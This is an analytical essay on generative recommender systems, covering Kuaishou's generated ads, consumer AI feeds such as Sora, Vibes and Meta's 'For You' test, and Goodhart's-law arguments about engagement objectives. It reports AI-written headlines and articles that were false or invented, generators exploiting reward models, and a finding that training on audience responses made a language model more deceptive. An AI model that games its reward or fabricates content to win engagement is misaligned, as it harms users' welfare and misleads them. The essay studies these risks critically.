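The action space grows over hours, as the system works through its queue, not within a single request. The system may make a new video because it predicts that a user will be interested, yet that user may never see it, because the system may predict something else the next time they open the app.

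The delay and the cost also limit how personal the videos can be. Kuaishou makes each video for a code and can show it to anyone for whom the model predicts that code. A production line that makes one video at a time, at 180 seconds each, would finish 480 a day. Making one new video a day for each of 400 million users would require more than 800,000 such lines.

Faster generation would change this, and Cheng and colleagues say they are working towards videos made on the spot. Xu and colleagues suggest that a platform could prepare only the opening of an ad and generate the rest while the user watches, taking their reactions into account. The action space would grow during a single viewing. They also suggest generating a new ad only when its expected benefit over an existing one exceeds the cost of making it.

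### What generation added in live tests

Cheng and colleagues tested Recommendation-as-Generation on Kuaishou's advertising platform against two systems that only select existing ads. One was the company's older ranking system, and the other used generative retrieval. They also tested the new content and style codes without any generated videos:

| System | Ad revenue compared with older ranking system | Ad revenue compared with generative retrieval |
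|---|---|---|
| Generative retrieval | +3.526% | – |
| Generative retrieval with the new codes | +4.460% | +0.902% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.462% | +1.870% |

In Cheng and colleagues' live test, the new codes alone raised revenue by 0.902%, while the system was still choosing from a fixed pool of ads. Adding generation and its reward training together brought the gain to 1.870%, yet Cheng and colleagues attribute all of it to personalised video generation. Even the additional gain of roughly one percentage point may come partly from choosing existing ads better, since the reward training also applies to the model that predicts the codes. They don't report how long the test lasted, how uncertain the figures are, or any live result other than revenue.

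An extra one per cent is valuable to a company of Kuaishou's size, but Kuaishou has so far made more money from improving retrieval than from generating videos. The successor to its advertising model, which generates no videos, added 3.07%.

The evidence on the videos' quality is also limited. Twenty people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, compared the agents' videos with videos from a more rigid production process. They preferred the agents' videos in 52.9% of comparisons and the others in 34.4%. This shows that the agents improve on an earlier method of automatic production, but not how their videos compare with ads made by people or what ordinary users think of them.

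MAPS reports larger gains, with 2.87% more clicks, 2.74% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) and 9.85% more revenue per user. These gains are over another system that generates ads, in one advertising scenario on Kuaishou, so they don't show how generated ads compare with selected ones.

Such gains do not require ads tailored to individual users. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) generated video ads on TikTok from product information and trained the system on how often people clicked, without using any data about the person watching. Clicks rose by 2.72%, conversions by 2.63%, and the total value of conversions to advertisers by 9.61%, compared with the same system before this training. A platform can therefore earn more by learning what works on its audience as a whole. The published tests do not isolate how much tailoring to the individual adds.

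Tailoring can also make ads worse in other respects. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sora 2 to plan and generate ads for 50 users, with five products each, and had another AI model score the results from 0 to 10. For ads that stand alone in a feed, the match with the user's interests rose from 1.52 to 5.09 when the system had data about the user, while the variety of each person's ads fell slightly, from 7.10 to 6.57. The changes were greater for ads inserted into a video the user was watching. The match rose from 2.24 to 8.32, but variety fell from 9.64 to 2.80 and faithfulness to the product from 9.58 to 7.89. The system sometimes applied a user's tastes too literally. For example, it could add shapes that resembled the Nike logo to an Adidas ad for someone who liked Nike.

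## Where are generated feeds in use, and have people kept using them?

The live tests on Kuaishou, Douyin and TikTok all involved advertisements. People see ads whether or not they want to, so a rise in ad revenue doesn't show that anyone would open an app to look at generated items. Several consumer products come closer to testing this. Google rewrites headlines in Discover, its personalised news feed for phones. OpenAI's Sora app and Meta's Vibes offered feeds made entirely of AI-generated videos. Meta also tested a "For You" feed in its Meta AI app, where tapping a suggested headline produced an article.

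| Product | Who starts the generation | What is personalised | What the system learns from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover headlines | Google | The choice of stories | "User satisfaction", in Google's words | Regular feature since January 2026 |
| Sora | A user, with a prompt | The choice of videos | Likes, comments, remixes, ChatGPT history and more | Closed in April 2026 |
| Vibes | A user, with a prompt | The choice of videos | Unclear | Still running, as an experiment |
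| Meta AI "For You" | Meta, with a headline that the reader taps | The topics | Unclear | Meta announced its removal in June 2026 |

### Google Discover's headlines

Owners of Google Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones can open Discover with a swipe from the home screen. Pixel Envy's *Generative Clickbait, Brought to You by Google and Meta* quotes The Verge's Sean Hollister, who noticed that Google was replacing publishers' headlines there with AI-written ones of about four words. Google has long rewritten page titles in its search results, but the new headlines went further and some were false. 9to5Google complained that its article saying a faster type of wireless charger rarely makes much difference appeared in Discover as "Qi2 slows older Pixels". Another story appeared under the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", although according to Android Authority it did not reveal the price.

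Both errors made the story sound more newsworthy than it was. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* points out that Google's rules for Discover forbid clickbait. But a model can produce clickbait just by cutting a careful sentence down to four words, so the errors don't show that Google trained its model to attract clicks.

Google at first described the headlines as a small experiment. In January 2026 it told The Verge that they were now a feature, because they perform well for "user satisfaction". This term could refer to survey answers, clicks or return visits, and these measures can disagree, as Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter showed.

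Google has also changed the format to what Android Authority describes as "trending topic" cards, which combine several outlets' stories under one AI-written title. Tapping the title opens an AI-written summary, and another link leads to the individual stories with their original headlines. The notice that AI wrote the text appears only after the reader taps "See more", so a reader can easily blame the publisher for a mistake. Mistakes have continued, including the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* cites as incorrect. The article also reports that Google has tried AI-written headlines in its main search engine, though Google says it has no plans to introduce them there.

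Discover is the most limited of these cases because Google changes only how it presents articles that journalists wrote. It chooses stories for each reader, but the published examples don't suggest that it writes a different headline for each reader. Discover's continued use is also weak evidence of demand for generated items, because people open it for the news and get the new headlines with it.

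### Sora's launch and closure

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, hoping to build a social network around AI video. Users typed a description, and the Sora 2 model generated a short clip that others could watch, comment on or remix. Users could also put themselves and their friends into videos with a feature called "cameos".

Every video in the Sora feed was generated from a user's idea, and a recommender decided who saw it. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the information the company might use for this: the accounts a person followed, the videos they liked, commented on or remixed, their approximate location and, unless they opted out, their ChatGPT history. Users could also describe what they wanted to see. OpenAI said it had designed the ranking to encourage people to make videos instead of scrolling passively.

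Sora rose to the top of Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, had expected to prefer Vibes, which Meta had launched a few days earlier. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he concedes that the download charts proved him wrong and suggests he underestimated the appeal of clips with users' friends or jokes about the real world. If he is right, much of Sora's early appeal came from other people, and a system that only matched videos to a viewer's interests would have lacked that appeal.

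Interest in OpenAI's Sora app faded. Axios reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026. Daily users peaked at about a million and later dropped below 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day*. Even at its peak, Sora had far fewer users than Kuaishou.

The same report put Sora's losses at roughly a million dollars a day, a figure that came from one unnamed person. With fewer than 500,000 daily users, that amounts to

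$1,000,000 / 500,000 = $2

or more per daily user per day, or over $60 a month. For comparison, *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included a limited number of Sora 2 clips, as $20 a month. The calculation is rough, because the loss and the number of users may date from different months. It does suggest why a feed in which every viewer can order new videos is expensive. Kuaishou can spread the cost of an ad over many viewers, while many of Sora's videos may have had hardly any besides the people who made them.

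OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, 2026, and the app stopped working on April 26. The company said it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), all the leading AI companies were short of computing power, and OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had reportedly already moved Sora's computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, for programming and business products. Axios also links the decision to a possible stock market listing, since unprofitable consumer products were the obvious thing to cut beforehand.

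Besides the cost, the Journal reported copyright problems and a fear inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Users had made videos of dead celebrities, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson, doing outlandish things. OpenAI restricted these only after families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed when Sora closed, before any money changed hands.

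The closure is therefore weak evidence about demand. Hundreds of thousands of people may still have been using Sora every day, and OpenAI might have kept it if video had cost less to make or if its computers had been less useful elsewhere. The earlier fall in daily users is better evidence, since OpenAI's costs do not explain why people stopped opening the app. But some people may have come for the novelty, and others may have left because of the new restrictions on famous faces. Without a comparison group, the totals do not show how many would have stayed for better videos.

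Sora also did not test what would happen if a system learned from its viewers what to make. Its recommender could only show videos that users had thought to ask for. In its account of the feed, OpenAI describes using likes and remixes to rank videos but does not mention using them to train the video generator. Sora's decline is evidence against the idea that people will keep watching AI videos simply because anyone can make one, but a generator trained on engagement could do better or worse.

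### Vibes after Sora

Meta's Vibes works much as Sora did. *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes it as a feed in the Meta AI app where people can make a video from a prompt, or change the music or style of someone else's. They can then post the result to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook. Meta promised that the feed would become more personalised over time.

The Meta AI app initially grew quickly. *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025) cites estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures internet traffic, that people were installing the app 300,000 times a day in October 2025, up from fewer than 200,000 a few weeks before. Comparing its 2.7 million daily users with Sora's much lower peak is misleading because the app also contains a chatbot and the controls for Meta's AI glasses, so some of those people may never have watched a video in Vibes.

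Meta's own figures leave the same gap. *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025), Meta's November announcement, says that the generation of images and videos in the Meta AI app had grown more than tenfold since Vibes launched. With its results for the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported that the amount of content generated in the app had tripled in a year, but the baseline is unclear because the app had launched only in April 2025. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* objects that Vibes had only existed since September, so growth was almost inevitable once Meta had given people an easy way to make videos. Both figures also count only what people made, so a few enthusiasts could raise them by making thousands of videos that no one else watches.

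Meta started testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico in February 2026, citing "strong early traction". It kept investing in the technology after OpenAI withdrew, and in July it released new image and video generators, described in its *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. In August, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed Vibes among the company's experimental apps. The article is mainly about another of these apps, Pocket, which also relies on people for ideas. Users describe small games, an AI model builds them, and other people play or remix them in a feed.

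By the autumn, Meta's biggest success in consumer AI was Muse, an assistant that carries out online tasks for its users. Muse had more than 902,000 downloads in its first six days, compared with 773,000 for the Meta AI app over the same period after its launch, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. The article describes the older app as focused on generating images and short videos. Vibes has outlasted Sora, but this may be as much because Meta is willing to pay for experiments as because of the number of viewers.

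Far more people use Facebook and Instagram than any of these apps, so it matters more whether Meta puts generated items into its main feeds. The figure in Meta's results for the end of 2025 does not show whether it does, because it concerned content that people made in the Meta AI app. Users can post such content to the main feeds themselves, such as a video of their Muse avatar dancing (Tom's Guide, *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*).

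Meta uses language models in these feeds to help choose from existing posts rather than to generate new ones. Business Today's *Can't stop doomscrolling on Instagram?* reports Meta as saying that the models analyse all public posts and short videos to identify their topic, tone and quality. The recommender combines this with each user's behaviour to predict which posts they will watch to the end, like or share, which may make the feed more engaging.

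### What Meta made without waiting for a prompt

Meta has also tried to supply its feeds with content of its own. Meta executive Connor Hayes predicted, in an interview quoted in 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, that AI characters would have accounts on Facebook and Instagram and would "generate and share content". Meta had already run such accounts. 404 Media calls them a "colossal failure" and reports, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that they had stopped posting about ten months earlier because users "almost universally ignored them". But the posts were bland and each character posted for everyone, so the failure is weak evidence about how people would respond to items made to suit one person.

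The "For You" test in the Meta AI app was closer to that. Robert Hart, a reporter at The Verge in London, found a page of cards, each with a picture and a headline, that had been in the app for at least a few months. When he tapped one, the app sent Meta's chatbot a hidden prompt, and the chatbot wrote an article on the spot (Hart, 2026, *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*). The prompt, which Hart later found in his chat history, contained background information on the card and a statement that the user was responding to a "proactive feed card".

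When Hart tapped the same card again, he got a slightly different story. When he typed the headline into a separate chat, he got a completely different answer, presumably because the chatbot no longer had the hidden information. So Meta had chosen the subject and written the headline, and the reader only tapped. Unlike Kuaishou's video ads, a short article can be written while the reader waits, so Meta's app could add to the set of available items during a single visit.

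The topics suited the readers, or at least a rough idea of who they were. Hart's cards were about tea, pubs, football, the royal family and queuing. A colleague got stories about luxury watches, including "My fake Rolex experiment".

The articles mostly repeated the idea in the headline, cited no sources and sometimes referred to unnamed experts or research that did not exist. Hart traced a story about a royal butler's views on tea and milk to a 2018 BBC comedy series. The Rolex story was a first-person account of an experiment that apparently never took place. A picture for an article on royal finances showed two copies of Queen Elizabeth II, who died in 2022. Meta has said it wants people to know when AI has made a post, but Hart saw no label on the feed or the articles.

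Meta's explanation changed within a day. A spokesperson first told Hart that the company was testing a daily feed that "proactively shares tips, content, and recommendations tailored to your interests", then sent almost the same statement without the word "proactively". In a third statement, Meta said that the feed was a test for a limited number of users, and that it would remove the feed and had "no plans to move forward with" it. Infobae's *Meta prueba un 'feed' de artículos 'clickbait' generados por IA* (2026) also reported the decision. Hart doubted that the test was very limited, since at least three of his colleagues had the feature too.

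Meta withdrew the feed after a journalist's questions, so its removal doesn't show whether readers liked it. The company didn't tell Hart what the feed was for or what safeguards it had. His examples come from a handful of accounts at one publication, so they show that the system invented stories but not how often.

It is also unknown whether the feed learned from its readers. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) reports that Meta has long reserved the right to use almost anything people share with Meta AI to target advertisements or improve its models. The same article mentions Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that offers information based on a person's interests before they ask for it. Observers thought Pulse was well suited to advertising. A company could record which of these cards people tap and use that data to train the model that writes them. But language models can imitate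 clickbait headlines without this training, because the text they learn from already contains many, and nothing in Hart's account indicates that Meta trained its model on taps.

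## Does a wider choice of items make a flawed objective more harmful?

Kuaishou trains its ad generator on engagement, but there is no public evidence that any of the consumer feeds does the same. The case for worrying about those feeds is therefore mostly theoretical. Flaws in a proxy may do more damage when the system can generate items that score higher than any existing item.

### Karpathy's argument

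Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case on X in June 2025, soon after Google released the video generator Veo 3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes his post at length. He wrote that video platforms had until then chosen from a finite set of videos that people had made at some expense. Creators learned what people liked, and algorithms learned which video to show to whom. Karpathy called this combination "a very, very poor optimizer", even though people are already addicted to TikTok.

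Karpathy pointed out that generating a video with a neural network is a differentiable process, which means engineers can calculate how a small change to the network's parameters would change the video. If they also have a formula that scores videos, they can work out which changes would raise the score, make them, and repeat. This is gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. A company could use it to optimise videos directly for engagement, ad clicks or the dilation of viewers' pupils. Karpathy thought that revising the prompts, without changing the network, might be powerful enough. He was not sure that people would like the optimised videos.

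The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that AI video could raise young people's viewing from three hours a day to twelve, but offers no evidence for this figure.

To reach the conclusion that generation makes a flawed objective more harmful, the argument needs four premises:

1. For a given user, some items that don't exist yet would score higher than anything in the catalogue.
2. A generator can find and make these items.
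3. Among these items, the highest-scoring ones are bad for the user.
4. Nothing else stops the system from showing them.

Karpathy's post argues for the first two, only hints at the third and does not discuss the fourth.

### What a larger set of items guarantees

Let S(i) be the score of item i, and W(i) the user's welfare from seeing it, with zero meaning no effect and negative numbers meaning harm. As before, C is the catalogue and G is everything the generator can produce. As with selected and generated ads, adding items cannot lower the best score:

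max S(i) over C ∪ G ≥ max S(i) over C

The same is true of whole feeds. The action space A(C) is a subset of A(C ∪ G), so the best list in the larger space scores at least as high as the best list in the smaller one.

With a larger set of items, the welfare of the chosen item may rise, fall or stay the same, because the system does not use welfare to choose it. A system that maximised welfare, W, instead of S would never do worse with the larger set. Generation adds both better and worse items, and the objective determines which of them the user sees.

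Suppose a recommender has two existing items for a user and a generator adds two more:

| Item | Origin | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking tutorial | Catalogue | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Celebrity gossip | Catalogue | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Baking lesson for the user's own oven | Generated | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| False crime story set in the user's street | Generated | 0.90 | −0.5 |

A ranking-only recommender shows the gossip, and the user's welfare is 0.4. With all four items available, a recommender with the same objective shows the crime story, and welfare falls to −0.5. If the system has to exclude items with negative welfare, it shows the personalised baking lesson, and welfare is 0.7, higher than any item in the catalogue could provide.

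Even a small weight on welfare would make the system choose the baking lesson. If the system maximises S + λW, the crime story scores 0.90 − 0.5λ and the baking lesson scores 0.75 + 0.7λ, so the lesson scores higher whenever λ is greater than 0.15 / 1.2 = 0.125.

But a real platform has to estimate W, and if its estimate for the crime story is too high by 0.5, the story passes the test. The minimums in the reward that Cheng and colleagues use work much like this test, but none of them concerns welfare.

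### Why a noisy score is not enough for harm

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen. The examples below apply them to recommenders:

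| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes noise, so the top items are partly just lucky | The top video is good, but not as good as its score suggests |
| Extremal | The usual link between score and goal breaks down at extreme scores | People usually enjoy videos that they watch to the end, but not one that they feel unable to stop watching |
| Causal | Raising the score directly breaks its link with the goal | Autoplay increases watch time without making anyone enjoy the videos more |
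| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | Spammers buy likes |

A wider choice of items matters most for the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, because both arise from selecting items with higher scores, though their consequences are very different.

In the regressional case, harder selection still helps. Suppose that an item's score is its true value to the user plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any high score is then value and half is error:

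| Items to choose from | Expected top score | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With a million items, the score overestimates the chosen item's value by more, but the user gets a better item. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are not the best players, but they are probably better than a random selection.

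A wider choice of items makes a flawed objective more harmful only if score and value systematically conflict among high-scoring items, or if the score's error is occasionally enormous.

### Conflict at high scores

An error may depend on an item's value. For example, a watch-time predictor may overrate gripping but worthless videos more than others. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if worse items tend to have larger positive errors. For normal distributions, the expected true value of an item with a high score m is approximately

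(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

If the value varies more than the error, a + c is always positive, and choosing from more items raises the expected value of the best-scoring one. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives an expected value of −0.25 · m, which is −1.1 for the best-scoring of a thousand items and −1.7 for the best-scoring of a million.

In that example, items with higher scores have lower value throughout the catalogue, so a company could notice the problem by surveying its users. An extremal failure is harder to notice because score and value can agree for all ordinary items and conflict only for more extreme ones. Engineers learn how score relates to value from items that people have made, but a generator can produce items outside that range. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says that behaviour may change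 with little or no warning.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect a conflict. Screen space and attention are limited, so at some point more of one good thing means less of another. Its example is a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

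Suppose that a chronological feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system gradually raises the proxy:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, then does harm, and finally leaves everyone worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it pushes everything the proxy omits to its minimum. They also prove that total value can fall below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and if something the proxy omits can fall far enough.

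This model has no catalogue, so the system can adjust all four quantities freely. The model therefore describes a generator better than it describes a ranking-only recommender. If people have made nothing that would take the feed beyond the halfway stage, a ranking-only recommender stops there, with a total value of 20. A generator that can make the missing items may continue to the end.

Even a small error in the proxy can cause harm. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a large reward for reaching a goal, but must then wait a very long time before trying again. A slightly wrong proxy also gives the agent a twentieth of that reward for each moment it spends at an intermediate stage. The best strategy under this proxy is to stay at that stage forever and never reach the goal. Similarly, a feed trained with a little credit for browsing, because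 browsing helps people find good videos, could learn to keep them browsing.

### Errors that are occasionally enormous

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, as with people's wealth but not their height. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields items that are no better than average, because extreme scores are then almost always due to extreme errors.

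As a simplified example, suppose that values and errors are independent and normal, as before, but that the scoring model also overrates one item in 100,000 by a further 20 points. A set of 1,000 items has only a 1% chance of containing such an item, so the expected value of the top item remains about 2.3. A set of a million contains about ten. One of them will almost certainly rank first, and the expected value falls to about 1.1.

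With independent errors, users lose the benefit of selection, but on average they do no worse than with a random item. They can do worse if the largest errors occur for the worst items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which harder selection makes the expected value fall without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance for good and bad items, but the errors for bad items have a heavier tail.

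El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose users gradually come to like what they have seen. The algorithm is chosen using a measure of satisfaction that is calculated as if tastes were ten times more resistant to this influence than they are. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction, which would reassure most companies. However, the version that scores highest on the measure, with 61,099 points, achieves an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with satisfaction across all versions and still be badly wrong about the one with the highest score.

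To test whether real scoring models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models that rate chatbot answers. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the distributions of scores mostly looked normal. When they deliberately searched for texts with extreme rewards, they found only modest rewards. This is reassuring, but the researchers caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of value, and that later reward models may behave differently. Models that predict engagement with videos may differ too.

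The upper limit of 1 on a predicted click probability doesn't help much. Compressing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged, so the same item still comes first.

### Does the catalogue already contain the best items?

The assumption that much higher-scoring items exist outside the catalogue is least certain for the largest platforms. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of a thousand items is expected to score 3.2 standard deviations above average. The figure is 4.9 for a million items, 6.1 for a billion and 7.1 for a trillion. Each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before, so a platform with billions of videos may gain little from making more of the same kind.

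But a generator can aim for a high score instead of producing items at random. Most of those billions of videos are also irrelevant to any particular user. Someone who speaks only Welsh and wants to repair an old sewing machine may find nothing suitable. Cheng and colleagues say they generate videos mainly to serve interests that the existing pool doesn't cover.

Platforms don't fully exploit the catalogues they have, either, so engagement can rise even without generated items. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily changed what its recommender showed people, in a campaign meant to improve their welfare. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from their responses to match items to people better, and that this raised engagement after the campaign.

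Generated ads raised Kuaishou's revenue by roughly one percentage point, but this does not settle whether a wider choice of items makes a flawed objective more harmful. The gain may be small because the existing ads were already good or because the generator is still poor.

### Can a generator learn from human responses?

Karpathy's argument has a technical gap. Because the generator is differentiable, engineers can calculate how a change in the network would alter a pixel, but they have no formula for how the altered pixel would affect how long someone watches.

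They can get round this by training a reward model on past responses, since a reward model is itself a differentiable network. They can also use reinforcement learning, which only needs a score for each finished item. If p(y) is the probability that the generator produces item y, and R(y) is the reward, then

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇ log p(y)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. On the right-hand side, it applies only to the generator's own probabilities, so R(y) can be anything someone can record, including a real person's click. The training at Kuaishou works this way.

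Other methods leave the generator unchanged. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that tries different thumbnails on a video platform and increasingly shows those that attract more viewers. A model of image quality provides the system's initial guesses, so fewer people see bad thumbnails while it learns.

People can do the same by hand with prompts. In Latent Space's *The Hyperstitions of Moloch* (2025), the investor Olivia Moore describes using Veo 3 to make short, soothing videos for TikTok. Cracking open dragon eggs failed, slicing fruit did well, and lava seemed to work in any format. Karpathy's suggestion amounts to automating this trial and error on a far larger scale.

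Companies can also simulate users' responses. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a model that predicts whether a user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a video. According to its instructions for producing training examples, these signals are inconsistent. Someone may enjoy a video without pressing "like", and a friendly comment may express only sympathy or politeness.

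There is some evidence that training makes a generator better at what its reward measures. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, training raised the average match between videos and predicted interests from 0.707 to 0.828. But they never turned off the engagement reward, so the tests do not show how much it changed the videos.

### Will the generator exploit the model or the viewer?

Reward models are least reliable for items unlike those they were trained on, and a generator may produce such items. *CHASE* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised a model for a learned reward. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation made the model's results worse, as measured by a separate "gold" model that the researchers treated as the truth.

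If a generated video scores highly only because a reward model overestimates its appeal, the user will scroll past it, so this kind of error does little to support the argument that generation is dangerous. The gap between predicted and actual engagement is a separate problem from the gap between actual engagement and the user's welfare. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, draw a related distinction between an item's utility to a user and the estimate that the system maximises. They list the unrestricted output of generative models among the sources of new risks.

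Companies have a strong incentive to correct errors in predicted engagement, because these errors cost them money. One common method, as Kuaishou does, is to penalise the generator for departing too far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. The generator can produce a vastly overrated item so rarely that its overall behaviour hardly changes, but the item's huge reward still raises the average reward. A more dependable remedy is to show the items to real people and retrain the reward model on the results.

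However, real clicks don't correct the difference between engagement and welfare. As the reward model improves, the generator gets better at producing what people engage with, and their welfare depends more on whether engagement is good for them. It isn't always, as Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter showed for political tweets. Experiments have also shown that training a language model on an audience's responses can make it more deceptive.

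None of this proves that welfare generally falls when engagement rises above the highest level any existing item achieves. A better lesson and a more addictive video could both exceed that level, and no published experiment measures which a generator trained on engagement would make more often.

### Would harmful items drive users away?

Measuring success over a longer period can penalise some harmful items even if the objective doesn't explicitly include welfare, because users who are made miserable may not come back. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that selects videos for push notifications. Training on clicks alone led it to recommend clickbait, so its developers added a reward based on what people watched after opening the notification, with negative feedback for videos they disliked.

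This only works if the company can detect the damage. Suppose a user's future visits are worth 100 points, on the same scale as the scores in the earlier example. The false crime story scores 0.15 more than the baking lesson, so it is a bad choice for the company if it raises the user's chance of leaving by more than 0.15 percentage points. If 5% of users leave in a normal month, an experiment would need about 340,000 people in each group to detect such a difference reliably. A large platform can run this test for a type of video, such as crime stories in general, but not for a single video that it made for one person.

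People also don't always leave when something is bad for them. They may stay out of habit or because their friends use the same app, and a false story may mislead them without making them unhappy with the app. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that long-term retention is a proxy for satisfaction. Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being instead, but the problem of optimising a recommender for it is still unsolved.

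## Had creators already made content to suit the algorithm?

A recommender that generates content is less new than a comparison with a fixed catalogue suggests. Creators watch which of their videos a platform promotes and make more of the same kind, so even a recommender that only ranks existing items influences which items exist later. Its catalogue grows much as Kuaishou's stock of generated ads does, with people in place of video agents. If creators already supply whatever scores well, the catalogue was always partly the recommender's own product, and a generator removes no limit on what can be recommended that creators hadn't already removed.

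### A game between creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what creators would do if a platform ranked by engagement and they all responded rationally. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of clickbait, k, which stands for any trick that raises engagement but annoys the user. In their simplest example,

engagement = q + k

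user's utility = q − k/t + α

creator's cost = q + γk

Here t is the user's tolerance of clickbait, α is the utility of an item made with no effort, and γ is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A utility of zero means the user would be just as happy doing something else.

The game has four stages:

1. All creators choose q and k at the same time. They know what kinds of user exist but not which one will turn up.
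2. A user arrives.
3. The platform sets aside any item that would give this user negative utility, and recommends the one with the highest engagement among the rest.
4. The user consumes it and its creator earns 1 point. Every creator pays the cost of their own item, whether or not anyone saw it.

In an equilibrium, no creator can do better by changing only their own choice. Creators have to randomise, because a rival could narrowly outdo any creator whose choice was predictable.

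Suppose that there are two creators, clickbait is free (γ = 0), and both t and α are 1. They could make items such as these:

| Item | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clickbait only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Well made, no clickbait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Well made, with clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The user would prefer the well-made item without clickbait, but it loses to pure clickbait. Creators add clickbait until the user is about to leave. After that, they can only beat each other by raising quality, which makes the user willing to tolerate more clickbait. In equilibrium, the recommended item has an average quality of 2/3, and the user's utility is zero.

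If the platform instead picked items at random, effort would not improve a creator's chances, so no creator would make an effort. The user would get an item with no quality and no clickbait, and a utility of 1. Ranking by engagement produces better-made items but leaves the user worse off. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this ranking is worse for users than random recommendation whenever all users have the same tolerance and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get no utility from either. With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random recommendation.

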